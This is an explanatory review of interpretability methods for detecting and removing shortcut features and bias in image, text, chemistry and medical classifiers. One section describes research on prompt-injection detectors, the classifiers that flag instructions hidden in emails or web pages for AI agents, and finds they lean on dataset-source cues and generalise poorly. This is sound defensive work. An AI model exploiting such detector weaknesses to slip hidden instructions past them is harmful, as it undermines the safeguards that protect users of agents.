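In 2024, Marks and colleagues used such features to repair a classifier with a planted bias. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a later critique, describes the experiment. The classifier had to tell nurses from professors by their professional biographies. In the training data, every nurse was a woman and every professor was a man. The classifier was a linear model that used the activations of Pythia 70M, a small language model, averaged over all the tokens in a biography.

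The repair method, SHIFT (short for Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. Rank the features of several sparse autoencoders by their effect on the classifier's accuracy, using a version of integrated gradients.
2. Have a person inspect the top features and judge whether each is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data with those features still switched off.

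On test biographies in which gender and occupation were unrelated, the original classifier was 63% accurate. Removing 55 features raised this to 88.5%, and further training raised it to 93%. A classifier trained on biographies without the planted link also reached 93%.

### Is the test too easy?

The critics object that gender in these biographies shows mainly in a few kinds of words, as it does in the GECOBench sentences, so a method that could only detect single words would pass the test. To check this, they separated the 55 features by their position in the model. Ten come from the embeddings, before the model has combined any token with its neighbours, so they can represent only single tokens. The other 45 come from later stages. The table shows accuracy in percent, overall and for the worst of the four combinations of gender and occupation.

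| Features removed | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5 | 76 |
| The 10 from the embeddings | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| The 45 from later stages | 84 | 58.5 |

The ten single-token features produce nearly all of the improvement. The later features by themselves also raise overall accuracy far above 63%, but accuracy on the worst group is much lower without the single-token features.

The critics then tried a method without autoencoders. They deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased training biographies and trained a new classifier, which reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group. This classifier used an earlier layer of Pythia than the original experiment did. With the original layer it reached only 86.5%, so deleting words matched SHIFT plus further training only when the critics used the earlier layer. With a different language model, they could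 train the classifier on averaged embeddings alone, and deleting the words gave 92.7%.

A commenter on the critique accepts these results and agrees that SHIFT worked as intended, since the classifier could not relearn gender once the features were gone. But the commenter argues that the experiment does not show SHIFT beats simpler methods. Removing the features may work only because it has the same effect as deleting the words, in which case SHIFT would fail wherever deletion fails. The commenter sees very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally and suggests comparing it with deletion on other tasks. In principle, SHIFT has the advantage that a person reading a ranked list of features might notice a problem they had not suspected, whereas deleting words requires already knowing that gender is the problem. The biography experiment did not test this, because the researchers already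 knew about the link.

### When behaviour does not reveal the problem

Methods like SHIFT, which look inside the model, are most useful when a developer can't collect counterexamples to the bias, such as biographies of male nurses and female professors. A developer who has such biographies will see the errors in an ordinary test and can correct them by training on the new examples.

Suppose every X-ray showing pneumonia comes from one hospital and every X-ray without it comes from another. Testing on these images could not distinguish a classifier that recognises pneumonia from one that recognises the hospital, because both would give the same answers. Collecting images that break this link might require moving sick patients between hospitals. But the two classifiers would use different internal features, and someone who could interpret those features could remove the ones that represent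 the hospital.

The biography experiment imitates this situation, because SHIFT repaired the classifier without any biographies of male nurses or female professors. In AuditBench, the agent could question the language models freely, so the situation was different, and tools that did not use the models' internals worked best. Even when counterexamples are scarce, gathering more of them is often simpler than interpreting the model.

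### A green dot on one axis

Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of features, and a shortcut can be spread over many of them. Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, tried to gather it in one place. Their medical image classifier is inherently interpretable from a certain point on. A large image network, which they leave unchanged, feeds 144 concepts that training discovers without labels. The score for diagnosis $k$ is

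$$\ell_k(x) = b_k + \sum_{u} g_u(x)\,W_{uk},$$

where $g_u(x)$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly concept $u$ is present in the image, $W_{uk}$ is the evidence it gives for the diagnosis, and $b_k$ is a constant. The system then groups the concepts into a few axes, six for skin images. Each axis has two poles that favour different diagnoses. One, for example, contrasts melanoma and moles with two kinds of keratosis. Because the grouping divides up every concept's evidence with nothing left over, the contributions of the axes add up to exactly the same score. A shortcut's evidence must therefore appear somewhere on the axes, though it need not all fall on one.

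To test this, Huang and colleagues drew a green dot at a random position on skin images, mostly on melanomas. They used a strong and a weak version. They then tested each classifier on images with the dot on the other diagnoses instead. Accuracy here is the average over the diagnoses.

| | Strong dot | Weak dot |
|---|---|---|
| Radius, in images 224 pixels wide | 10 pixels | 6 pixels |
| Melanomas with the dot in training | 90% | 80% |
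| Other lesions with the dot in training | 5% | 10% |
| Share of the dot's evidence on one pole of one axis | 83% | 74% |
| Accuracy with the dot on other diagnoses | 58.1% | 75.3% |
| The same after removing that axis | 78.0% | 80.5% |

A classifier trained without dots scored 84.9% on the same test, so removing the axis recovered most of the accuracy lost to the strong dot. Removing any other axis lowered accuracy slightly. Before the grouping, an inspector would have needed 12 of the 144 concepts to account for 80% of the dot's evidence, and retraining the classifier produced a largely different set of 12.

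The researchers then used MedSigLIP, a model that matches medical images with text, to name the pole. It compared the images at the two ends of the axis and ranked a list of terms by how well they described the difference. "A green dot" came first in all three training runs, ahead of 20 clinical terms and dots of five other colours. However, the researchers had put "a green dot" on the list themselves and had found the axis by comparing each image with and without the dot, neither of which an auditor could do without suspecting a dot.

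To find shortcuts that nobody had planted, Huang and colleagues searched the records that accompany the images. They flagged an axis if the property it tracked best was a circumstance such as the direction of the X-ray beam or the crowding of cells on a slide. They found five such axes across their data sets. To test whether a classifier relied on the circumstance, they checked whether it ranked patients less accurately when the circumstance pointed to the wrong diagnosis. For two axes that track the direction of the beam, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.66. For the other three it fell by less than 0.05, the limit they had set in advance, so they concluded that the classifiers did not rely on those circumstances.

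### Hiding a concept to measure it

*Hide and Seek* needs access only to a model's outputs, not its activations. The user types a concept, for example "smiling". A model that matches pictures with text finds the 50 images that best fit the description and locates the concept in each, in this case the mouth. The software then covers that region in one of seven ways, such as with blur, black or noise, and reruns the classifier. The concept's score for an image is how much the probability of the class drops, and the overall score is the average over the images, adjusted for how much the scores vary. In effect, this automates the counterfactual test for any concept that occupies a region. It cannot measure lighting or happiness, which have no region to cover.

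One test of this method used the planted blocks of colour described in the first section. As the classifiers became less accurate on clean images, the method's scores for real content also fell (correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 in the two image collections). The real content was 26 facial attributes in one collection and 103 objects and properties in the other. TCAV's scores had no significant relationship with accuracy in either collection. A method that imitates the classifier with a simpler model built from concepts gave contradictory results. Its correlations ranged from −0.84 to 0.71 across versions for faces, and were negative for every version on the other images.

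The block was not among the concepts, so a drop in scores across the whole list indicates that a classifier relies on something else but does not identify it. The researchers could also compare classifiers trained at eleven different rates, whereas an inspector with only one classifier has no earlier scores for comparison and may not notice that all its scores are low.

### Finding the bias in the classifier's mistakes

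Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, propose a way to pick out the suspicious concepts automatically. It requires images with correct class labels, but no group labels, which would record details such as the background behind each bird. The idea is that a biased classifier's mistakes follow a pattern. If it relies on water to recognise waterbirds, a waterbird that it misses probably looks like a waterbird but stands in front of trees, so the missing evidence is the water. A landbird that it calls a waterbird probably stands in front of water, which is the misleading evidence.

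The method first cuts the images that the classifier assigns to a class into patches and records the activations for each patch. It then finds a small number of concept vectors (ten for the birds) whose sums, in non-negative amounts, approximate these activations. For each misclassified image with activations $a$, it calculates how the activations would have to change to reduce the error $L$:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L,$$

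where $d$ is the size of the step. The classifier itself stays the same. Let $I_k(a)$ be 1 if concept $k$ is present in the activations and 0 if it is not. The bias score of the concept is

$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\underset{\text{missed}}{\text{mean}}\big[I_k(a') - I_k(a)\big] + \underset{\text{wrongly included}}{\text{mean}}\big[I_k(a) - I_k(a')\big]\Big).$$

If the correction adds "water" to 8 of 10 missed waterbirds and removes it from 6 of 10 landbirds that the classifier had called waterbirds, the score for "water" is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. A waterbird's shape should score lower, because the missed waterbirds already have it and the landbirds never did. Vitry and colleagues treat a score above 0.55 as a sign of bias, a threshold they chose on data where they knew the shortcut.

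To test whether the flagged concepts matter, they subtracted these concepts from the activations during classification, without retraining. They used two data sets. In the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, background matched bird type 95% of the time in training. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that the classifier sorts into blond and not blond, hair colour was linked to gender equally strongly. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ten training runs.

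| Concepts removed | Birds: overall | Birds: worst group | Hair: overall | Hair: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 45.9 | 95.3 | 43.4 |
| Flagged concepts | 86.4 | 63.8 | 94.9 | 53.8 |
| Same number at random | 84.8 | 43.7 | 94.1 | 45.4 |

For the birds, patches for the flagged concepts showed plants or open water, so a person could easily recognise the shortcut. This was harder for the portraits, where the flagged concepts concerned hair, lips, eyes and dark backgrounds, and none correlated strongly with gender. Removing them still helped the worst group on average, but the results of random removals varied so much between runs that the comparison is weak. The researchers suspect that gender is spread over the whole face and that a patch-based method can capture only parts of it.

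The method did worse on a third data set, coloured handwritten digits, where removing the flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the images used for the audit. This is probably because the network represents colour and shape together, so removing one damages the other. In classifiers trained without any link between colour and digit, no concept scored above 0.7, which Vitry and colleagues take as evidence that the method does not find biases where none exist. But at their own limit of 0.55, it still flagged an average of one or two concepts in these unbiased classifiers, and removing them made the classifiers less accurate.

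For developers who have group labels and can retrain the classifier, retraining is the better choice. Established retraining methods that use group labels reach 87% to 93% accuracy on the worst group of birds, though with a larger network. The gradient method also needs many mistakes to learn from, and a classifier may make too few on the available images.

### Features that reveal where a prompt came from

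Developers of AI agents use classifiers to detect malicious prompts, including instructions that attackers hide in emails or web pages for an agent to read. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) examines classifiers trained on 18 public data sets. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, and five, including the email archive of the energy company Enron, contain only harmless ones. A classifier can therefore use any sign of which data set a prompt came from to predict its label.

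A simple classifier could identify which data set a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, using sparse autoencoder features of Llama 3.1 8B. To measure how much this affects the detection of malicious prompts, Fomin trained classifiers on all the data sets but one and tested them on the one left out. A classifier using the model's raw activations had an AUC of 0.996 in a conventional test, where training and test prompts came from the same sources, but 0.912 on sources left out of training. For three other language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

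Fomin then looked for the features responsible. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in a classifier trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when data set $i$ is left out, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Suppose a feature for email formatting has a weight of −2, which counts towards "harmless", but only −0.2 when the Enron emails are missing. It keeps a tenth of its weight, so its retention is 0.1. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less. By this standard, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma 3 27B. Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.7 increases Llama's share from 14% to 56%. Low retention does not always indicate bias, because a feature that correctly detects a kind of attack found in only one data set will also lose its weight when that data set is missing.

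Removing the 14 features from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the drop on new sources. Removing the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the source reduced accuracy on new sources by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that the problem is hard to fix because information about the source and about malice overlaps. SHIFT worked on the biographies partly because gender and occupation were easy to separate.

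### "I hope it is correct"

Features can also help people inspect training data before or after a model learns from it. Jiang and colleagues run each text through a language model with a sparse autoencoder and record which features appear anywhere in the text. They then look for pairs of features that occur together more often than chance would predict, using the measure

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)},$$

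where $p$ is the share of texts with a feature or with both. It is 1 if the two features always occur together and 0 if they are independent. Many such pairs are trivial, like "dog" and "pet", so the researchers keep only pairs whose labels have dissimilar meanings.

To test the method on planted correlations, researchers hid ten texts with odd combinations, including Croatian with many emojis and baseball rules with slang, among 990 ordinary texts. The method found the combinations. A language model given the texts directly and asked to list unexpected correlations found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

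The researchers then applied the method to 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu 3, an open model that other developers had built from Llama 3.1 8B. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts were associated with a feature for "hope" in the answers, because many answers to maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct".

To test whether the model had learned this link, the researchers wrote new prompts that combined the suspected triggers in different ways. Tulu 3 produced the sentence, especially when a maths problem had several parts and involved a character. The same two properties also triggered it in some programming questions, where it had no connection to the original maths format. Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B never produced it. The sentence comes from a formatting instruction that Tulu 3's developers gave to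 the model that wrote the maths answers. It is unclear whether they wanted Tulu 3 to learn to produce it.

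## Bias that nobody planted

A hospital or drug company that inherits a biased dataset has no planted bias to check an explanation against. Researchers have still found unplanted bias in X-ray classifiers, drug discovery models and text classifiers. In each case they already had a reason to suspect bias, and they needed a separate test to confirm what the explanations suggested.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

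In 2020, many research groups presented classifiers that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) doubted these results because of how the groups had assembled their data. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so the groups took them from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicts the diagnosis perfectly, and a network can succeed by recognising an image's source.

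The groups had mostly published instructions instead of finished models. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the three researchers therefore built a representative model and varied its design, which gave them hundreds of models to audit. Their findings apply to close copies of the published classifiers, not the originals.

They used two collections. The first imitates the data behind the published classifiers. It combines 112,120 X-rays from one US hospital with 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, most of them cropped from scientific publications. The second was meant to be fairer, because all its images come from the same region of Spain: 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia and 1,596 of COVID-19 patients from several hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues report these AUCs:

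| Training data | Test on the same collection | Test on the other collection |
|---|---|---|
| First collection | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Second collection | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks trained on the first collection lost about half their advantage over guessing, and those trained on the second lost about 60%.

A network's performance can drop at new hospitals for reasons other than a shortcut. X-rays chosen for publication may show clearer signs of disease than X-rays of everyone who tested positive, which would make detecting the disease a different task in each set. But the gap in performance remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and it also remained when they used simpler networks.

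The Spanish collection was also imbalanced, even though all its images came from one region. Radiographers had sent the beam from front to back in 58.1% of the images from the COVID-19 source and 4.7% of the others. In the first collection, the corresponding figures were 26% and 40%. A network that learned from the Spanish images to treat this view as a sign of COVID-19 would therefore make mistakes on the first collection.

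### What the maps and generated X-rays showed

To find out what the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues computed saliency maps with expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines:

$$\phi_i(x) = \underset{x',\,\alpha}{\text{mean}}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Here $x'$ is a randomly chosen training X-ray without COVID-19, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With many X-rays as baselines, even a black area gets credit if the same area is brighter in some baselines and the network responds to the difference.

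The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as a doctor would hope. They also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which differ in style between the sources, and arrows and other annotations that appear only in the published images. They highlighted the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart too, although radiologists do not routinely look there for COVID-19. In one X-ray of a COVID-19 patient, the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

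One map is weak evidence because a network may have an unusual reason for a single prediction. Janizek told the university's Allen School that such a system can appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only after looking at many.

The researchers also trained a pair of image generators, one to make X-rays without COVID-19 look as if they came from the COVID-19 source and the other to do the reverse. Training penalized the generators when an image converted in one direction and back again did not match the original, which discouraged needless changes. The generators changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. They also added or removed the side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

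The generators show how the two sources differ, but they might add a marker that the classifier doesn't use. DeGrave and colleagues therefore ran the converted images through their classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class. At least one of the generators' changes must have affected the classification, but the test couldn't show which, because the generators had changed several things at once.

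### Swapping the markers

A counterfactual test separated these changes. The researchers exchanged the side markers of an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without it. In another X-ray without the disease, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appear in the COVID-19 images of the first collection. The paper gives the network's outputs as log odds, which correspond to these probabilities of COVID-19:

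| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Image with COVID-19 receives the other image's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Image without COVID-19 receives the other image's marker | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Image without COVID-19 has its shoulders moved up | 0.001% | 0.8% |

For comparison, they repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. At most four of the 1,000 had a larger effect than the real edit, so the networks do respond to markers and shoulders. But the network gave the first image the same diagnosis after its marker was removed, so it must have used other evidence, either from the lungs or from other shortcuts.

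Even the results at other hospitals may overstate how well the networks detect disease. Patients' position differs between positive and negative images in a similar way in both collections, so a network can use position to classify images in either one. DeGrave and colleagues also trained separate networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the beam, and these worked well at new hospitals too. They judge from several experiments that only a minority of the original networks' performance comes from signs of disease, though no test measured the share directly.

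DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Later work on the same X-rays

Other researchers have since found shortcuts in some of the same data. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) combined the published COVID-19 images with X-rays from the same US hospital. They trained only a small classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a network that had already learned from medical images and their captions.

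The classifier was 88.6% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative images. It classified every image from the US hospital correctly, but wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative images (40%) from the published collection. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this pattern.

The researchers examined why PubMedCLIP treated certain X-rays as similar. Their method, BiLRP, divides the similarity score of two images among pairs of regions, one from each image. In two example pairs, both showing COVID-19 patients, the similarity came from text printed on the X-rays. The method did not require diagnoses or a record of where the images came from, which an auditor may not have.

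The researchers did not report removing the text from the X-rays to confirm this. They did run a test of this kind on CLIP, the general-purpose model PubMedCLIP is based on, using photographs of trucks. Adding a logo to every photograph lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%, and switching off the internal features that responded most to text restored it to 85.0%.

A map cannot mark some shortcuts in COVID-19 data because they have no specific location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses classifiers that each respond to one kind of shortcut. If such a classifier can tell positive from negative images in a collection, the collection contains that shortcut. This test found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.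 Because it tests the data, it does not show whether a particular diagnostic model relies on sharpness. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that shortcut learning also occurs with other conditions and that adding data does not necessarily help.

### Molecules that fooled an accurate model

Drug developers use neural networks to predict which small molecules will bind to a protein, and they would also like to learn which part of a molecule is responsible for binding. A network could instead learn habits of the chemists who chose which molecules to test. *A Small Step Toward Generalizability* (2023) cites studies in which models separated binding from non-binding molecules by features of the small molecule alone, without using its interaction with the protein.

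For most proteins, nobody knows the complete rule for binding, so nobody can tell whether an explanation is right. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) dealt with this by inventing 16 rules, such as "naphthalene and no primary amine", and using them to label real molecules from a public database. The researchers planted no shortcut, so any bias came from the choice of molecules in the database, where some fragments happen to occur together.

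They tried to limit this bias by including equal numbers of molecules for every combination of the fragments in a rule. They then trained two kinds of network and used integrated gradients to score each atom. Their measure, the attribution AUC, is the probability that an atom belonging to the rule scores higher than one that does not. They reverse the scores for fragments that must be absent. The table shows four of the rules for one kind of network.

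| Rule for binding | AUC of the predictions | Attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Unbranched alkane, primary amine and carbonyl, but no ether | 0.996 | 0.76 |

The predictions were nearly perfect for every rule, but the attributions generally got worse as the rules became more complicated. Either integrated gradients had failed to describe the networks, or the networks had learned something other than the rules.

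To decide between these possibilities, the researchers looked for atoms that scored high but were not part of the rule, and altered the molecule there. One molecule contained the required amine, ether and phenyl, and the network predicted a 97% probability of binding. Several highlighted atoms in its ring structures were not part of the rule. The researchers changed those atoms and inserted an extra carbon next to the amine. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but the predicted probability fell to 20%. For another rule, changing a highlighted double bond to a single bond lowered the probability from 97% to 1.8%, again without breaking the rule.

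They found at least one such molecule for every rule whose attribution AUC was not high. *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry* (McCloskey, Taly and colleagues, 2019), the version published a year later, adds that this took only a few changes to a few molecules, inspected by hand. The attributions had been right about the networks. The accuracy on held-out molecules had been misleading because those molecules came from the same database as the training molecules.

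The researchers propose the same procedure as a check on real projects. A chemist who suspects a certain binding rule can relabel the project's own molecules by that rule, train a network and see whether the attributions recover it. They tried this with molecules tested on the protein ADRB2, using a rule that required a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a charged amine. The network's predictions had an AUC of 1.0, but the attribution AUC was 0.11, far below the 0.5 expected from random scores. Only the charged amine stood out consistently in the attributions. When the researchers altered a molecule to break the rule, the network still predicted binding with 99.5% probability.

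This check shows that the network cannot learn the suspected rule from the available molecules. It does not show what a network trained on real laboratory results has learned, though the same gaps in the data would probably mislead that network too. The alterations also require a chemist, because simply deleting an atom can produce an impossible molecule, and the network might react to that instead of to the missing atom.

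### UNMASK, step by step

DeGrave and colleagues noticed the markers by looking at maps, and McCloskey and colleagues had written the rules themselves. In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava automate the search for suspect patterns. Their introductory example is the word "never", which they report is associated with contradictions in a collection of sentence pairs, with an odds ratio of 2.86. An odds ratio is the odds of a label when a pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. It describes the training data, and a model trained on those data may or may not rely on the word to predict the label.

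In their detailed results, 2.86 belongs to a list of 21 negation words that includes "never". When the second sentence contains one of these words, 53% of the pairs are contradictions, compared with about 28% of the remaining pairs. The procedure for finding such patterns and testing a model for them has five steps:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. For the sentence pairs, this produced 625 candidates from 5,000 examples.
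2. Software removes duplicates, and another language model checks that the code does what its description says. This left 172 patterns.
3. A statistical test measures how strongly each pattern is associated with each label, with a correction for the large number of tests. The association must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and must appear again in examples held back for the purpose. A ranking by strength, frequency and precision then selects ten patterns.
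4. The trained classifier processes examples that have the pattern but a different label. If it predicts the associated label unusually often, the pattern stays on the list. All ten did, for both BERT and RoBERTa.
5. GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the pattern but should preserve the correct answer. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the probability of the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

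Each pattern is executable code, so a program can verify that an edit has removed it. A full run for the sentence pairs cost less than $10 in language-model fees.

The last step confirmed 9 of the 10 patterns for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa, with the same result in three training runs of each model. The table shows five of these patterns. The drops in the table appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were below 3 points for the patterns it did not use.

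| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's examples with the pattern | Average drop after removal (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | second follows from first | 3.49 | 88.5% | 15.0 | both |
| Second sentence has a negation word | contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | 7.9 | both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | neither | 3.26 | 9.1% | 11.1 | both |
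| First has "there", "was", "is" or "are", second has "no" or "none" | contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | 6.8 | BERT |
| First has "always", "all" or "every", second has "never", "none" or "no" | contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | 7.4 | neither |

The pattern with the highest odds ratio is the only one that the test did not confirm for either model. It appeared in the first section as a correlation that the models did not use, but the evidence for that is weak. The test used only 27 sentence pairs, and the researchers calculated that it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. Almost every pair that fits this pattern also fits a broader one, in which the two sentences contain opposite absolute terms, and the test did confirm the broader pattern for BERT.

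RoBERTa is a better example of a model that doesn't rely on a correlation in its training data. The test of the pattern with "there" and "no" used 78 pairs. Removing the pattern clearly lowered the probability BERT gave to a contradiction but had almost no effect on RoBERTa's.

Earlier research had shown that such models rely on shared words and negation, so Ravuru and Srivastava could partly check their procedure against known biases. The procedure found both. Retraining BERT to discount the confirmed patterns also raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on a test designed to expose reliance on shared words.

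### Sentiment and toxic comments

The procedure confirmed none of the patterns it tested for sentiment. It selected words such as "stupid" and "superb" in two collections of film reviews, with average odds ratios of about 5. There were enough examples to test five patterns in one collection and eight in the other. Removing these patterns changed BERT's probabilities by an average of 0.26 and 0.67 points, respectively, and none of the changes was significant.

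BERT may still use sentiment words, because the edits have to keep a review's sentiment and so presumably replace "superb" with other praise. The result shows that BERT does not depend on the particular word, which is desirable in a sentiment classifier. Retraining BERT to discount these words did not improve its accuracy on film reviews, which went from 92.1% to 91.9%. The sentiment tests used only one training run.

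For classifiers of toxic online comments, all ten patterns were confirmed for both models. Six contain words for religious, racial or sexual groups. Edits that removed religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 percentage points. But each edit also removed any other confirmed patterns in the comment, so the religious words alone may have had a smaller effect.

### How real bias differs from planted bias

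Each feature of a real bias tends to be a weaker clue than a planted one. The tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted determined the label, and their models almost always followed them. Nearly half of the sentence pairs with a negation word are not contradictions, and removing the word lowers BERT's probability by 8 points, which often leaves the answer unchanged. This effect would barely change the spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues, which counts only changed answers. One exception is the sentence "I hope it is correct" in Tulu 3, which had a specific origin in the training data.

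The COVID-19 data show that weak clues can add up to a strong bias. The source of an image predicted the diagnosis perfectly, and the network could recognise the source from markers, shoulders, borders and probably other features. When an experimenter plants one tag on chest X-rays, researchers can score an explanation by how much of the tag it covers. When there are many clues, an explanation that correctly highlights the marker still misses most of the bias, and removing the marker may not change the diagnosis. Removing several clues together, as UNMASK does, captures their combined effect but makes it hard to tell which ones mattered.

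Real bias is also hard to separate from the task. Sentences that share many words often do follow from each other. Patients X-rayed from front to back may well be sicker, since many of them cannot stand. DeGrave gives the example of a system that judges a patient to be elderly and infers a higher risk of COVID-19. The association may be correct, but it would mislead a doctor who expects the diagnosis to be based on the lungs. An experimenter can add a tag to an X-ray without changing the lungs, whereas the image generators changed the lungs and the markers together.

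Because of this entanglement, an auditor also lacks the clean comparison model that planting experiments use. The Spanish X-rays were meant to be a cleaner alternative, but they had a bias of their own.

Unlike a planting experiment, an audit of real data cannot count the shortcuts a method misses. The code UNMASK writes cannot express topic or style, so the procedure would miss shortcuts based on either. Published cases are also a selective sample, since researchers can describe only the biases they noticed. The three investigations show that explanations can lead researchers to real shortcuts, which a counterfactual test then confirms, but they do not estimate how often explanations fail to do so.

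## When a harmless or legitimate variable looks like bias

An explanation can give a high score to a variable that the model uses to correct an error in its other inputs. This variable, called a suppressor, has no relation to the label, so its high score looks like evidence of a shortcut, or of discrimination if the variable is a person's age or sex.

### How a variable unrelated to the label improves predictions

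Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, describe a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one region of the brain. The measurements contain noise, so the model also uses a probe in an unaffected region. In a simplified version, let $z$ be the signal, which is 1 for patients with epilepsy and −1 for everyone else, and let $\eta$ be the noise. The two features are

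$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta.$$

A model that had only $x_2$ could do no better than guessing, because the noise is unrelated to the disease. A model that has both features can subtract one from the other:

$$1 \cdot x_1 - 1 \cdot x_2 = z + \eta - \eta = z.$$

For a patient with epilepsy and noise of 0.4, $x_1$ is 1.4, $x_2$ is 0.4 and the difference is 1. The weights are 1 and −1, so someone who took the size of a weight as its importance would conclude that both probes provide equally strong evidence about epilepsy.

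In practice, a second measurement rarely contains exactly the same noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, therefore studied a version in which the noise in the two features is only correlated:

$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2.$$

Here $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The noise terms follow a normal distribution with mean zero, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $c$. Someone who knows $x_2$ can expect the noise in $x_1$ to be $(c s_1/s_2)\,x_2$, so the best possible model subtracts that amount from $x_1$. If we scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, they are

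$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}.$$

With $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, $c s_1/s_2$ is 1.01 and the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71. Subtracting $1.01x_2$ from $x_1$ reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29, which raises accuracy from 87% with $x_1$ alone to 97% with both features. Although $x_2$ is unrelated to the label, its weight is slightly larger in magnitude than that of $x_1$, which contains the signal. With $s_1^2 = 1$, $s_2^2 = 0.15$ and $c = -0.8$, the weight of $x_2$ is more than twice that of $x_1$.

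### Which methods give the suppressor importance

Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that popular methods give these two features. The table shows these scores for the model with weights 0.70 and −0.71, at the input $x_1 = 1.5$, $x_2 = 0.5$. Permutation importance and Pattern describe the whole model, so their scores are the same for every input.

| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
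|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 1.05 | −0.36 |
| SHAP, treating the features as independent | 1.05 | −0.36 |
| SHAP, accounting for their correlation | 0.75 | −0.06 |
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Pattern | 0.91 | 0 |

(The paper's printed formulas for integrated gradients and for Pattern's score for $x_1$ contain slips. The table follows the methods' definitions, and the slips do not affect which methods give $x_2$ a score of zero.)

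LIME's scores are roughly proportional to the gradient here, because the model is linear. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much the error grows. Shuffling $x_2$ increases the error because the model then subtracts the wrong noise. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an input that would change the answer, also involve the suppressor $x_2$. For an input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the smallest such change lowers $x_1$ by 0.49 and raises $x_2$ by 0.50.

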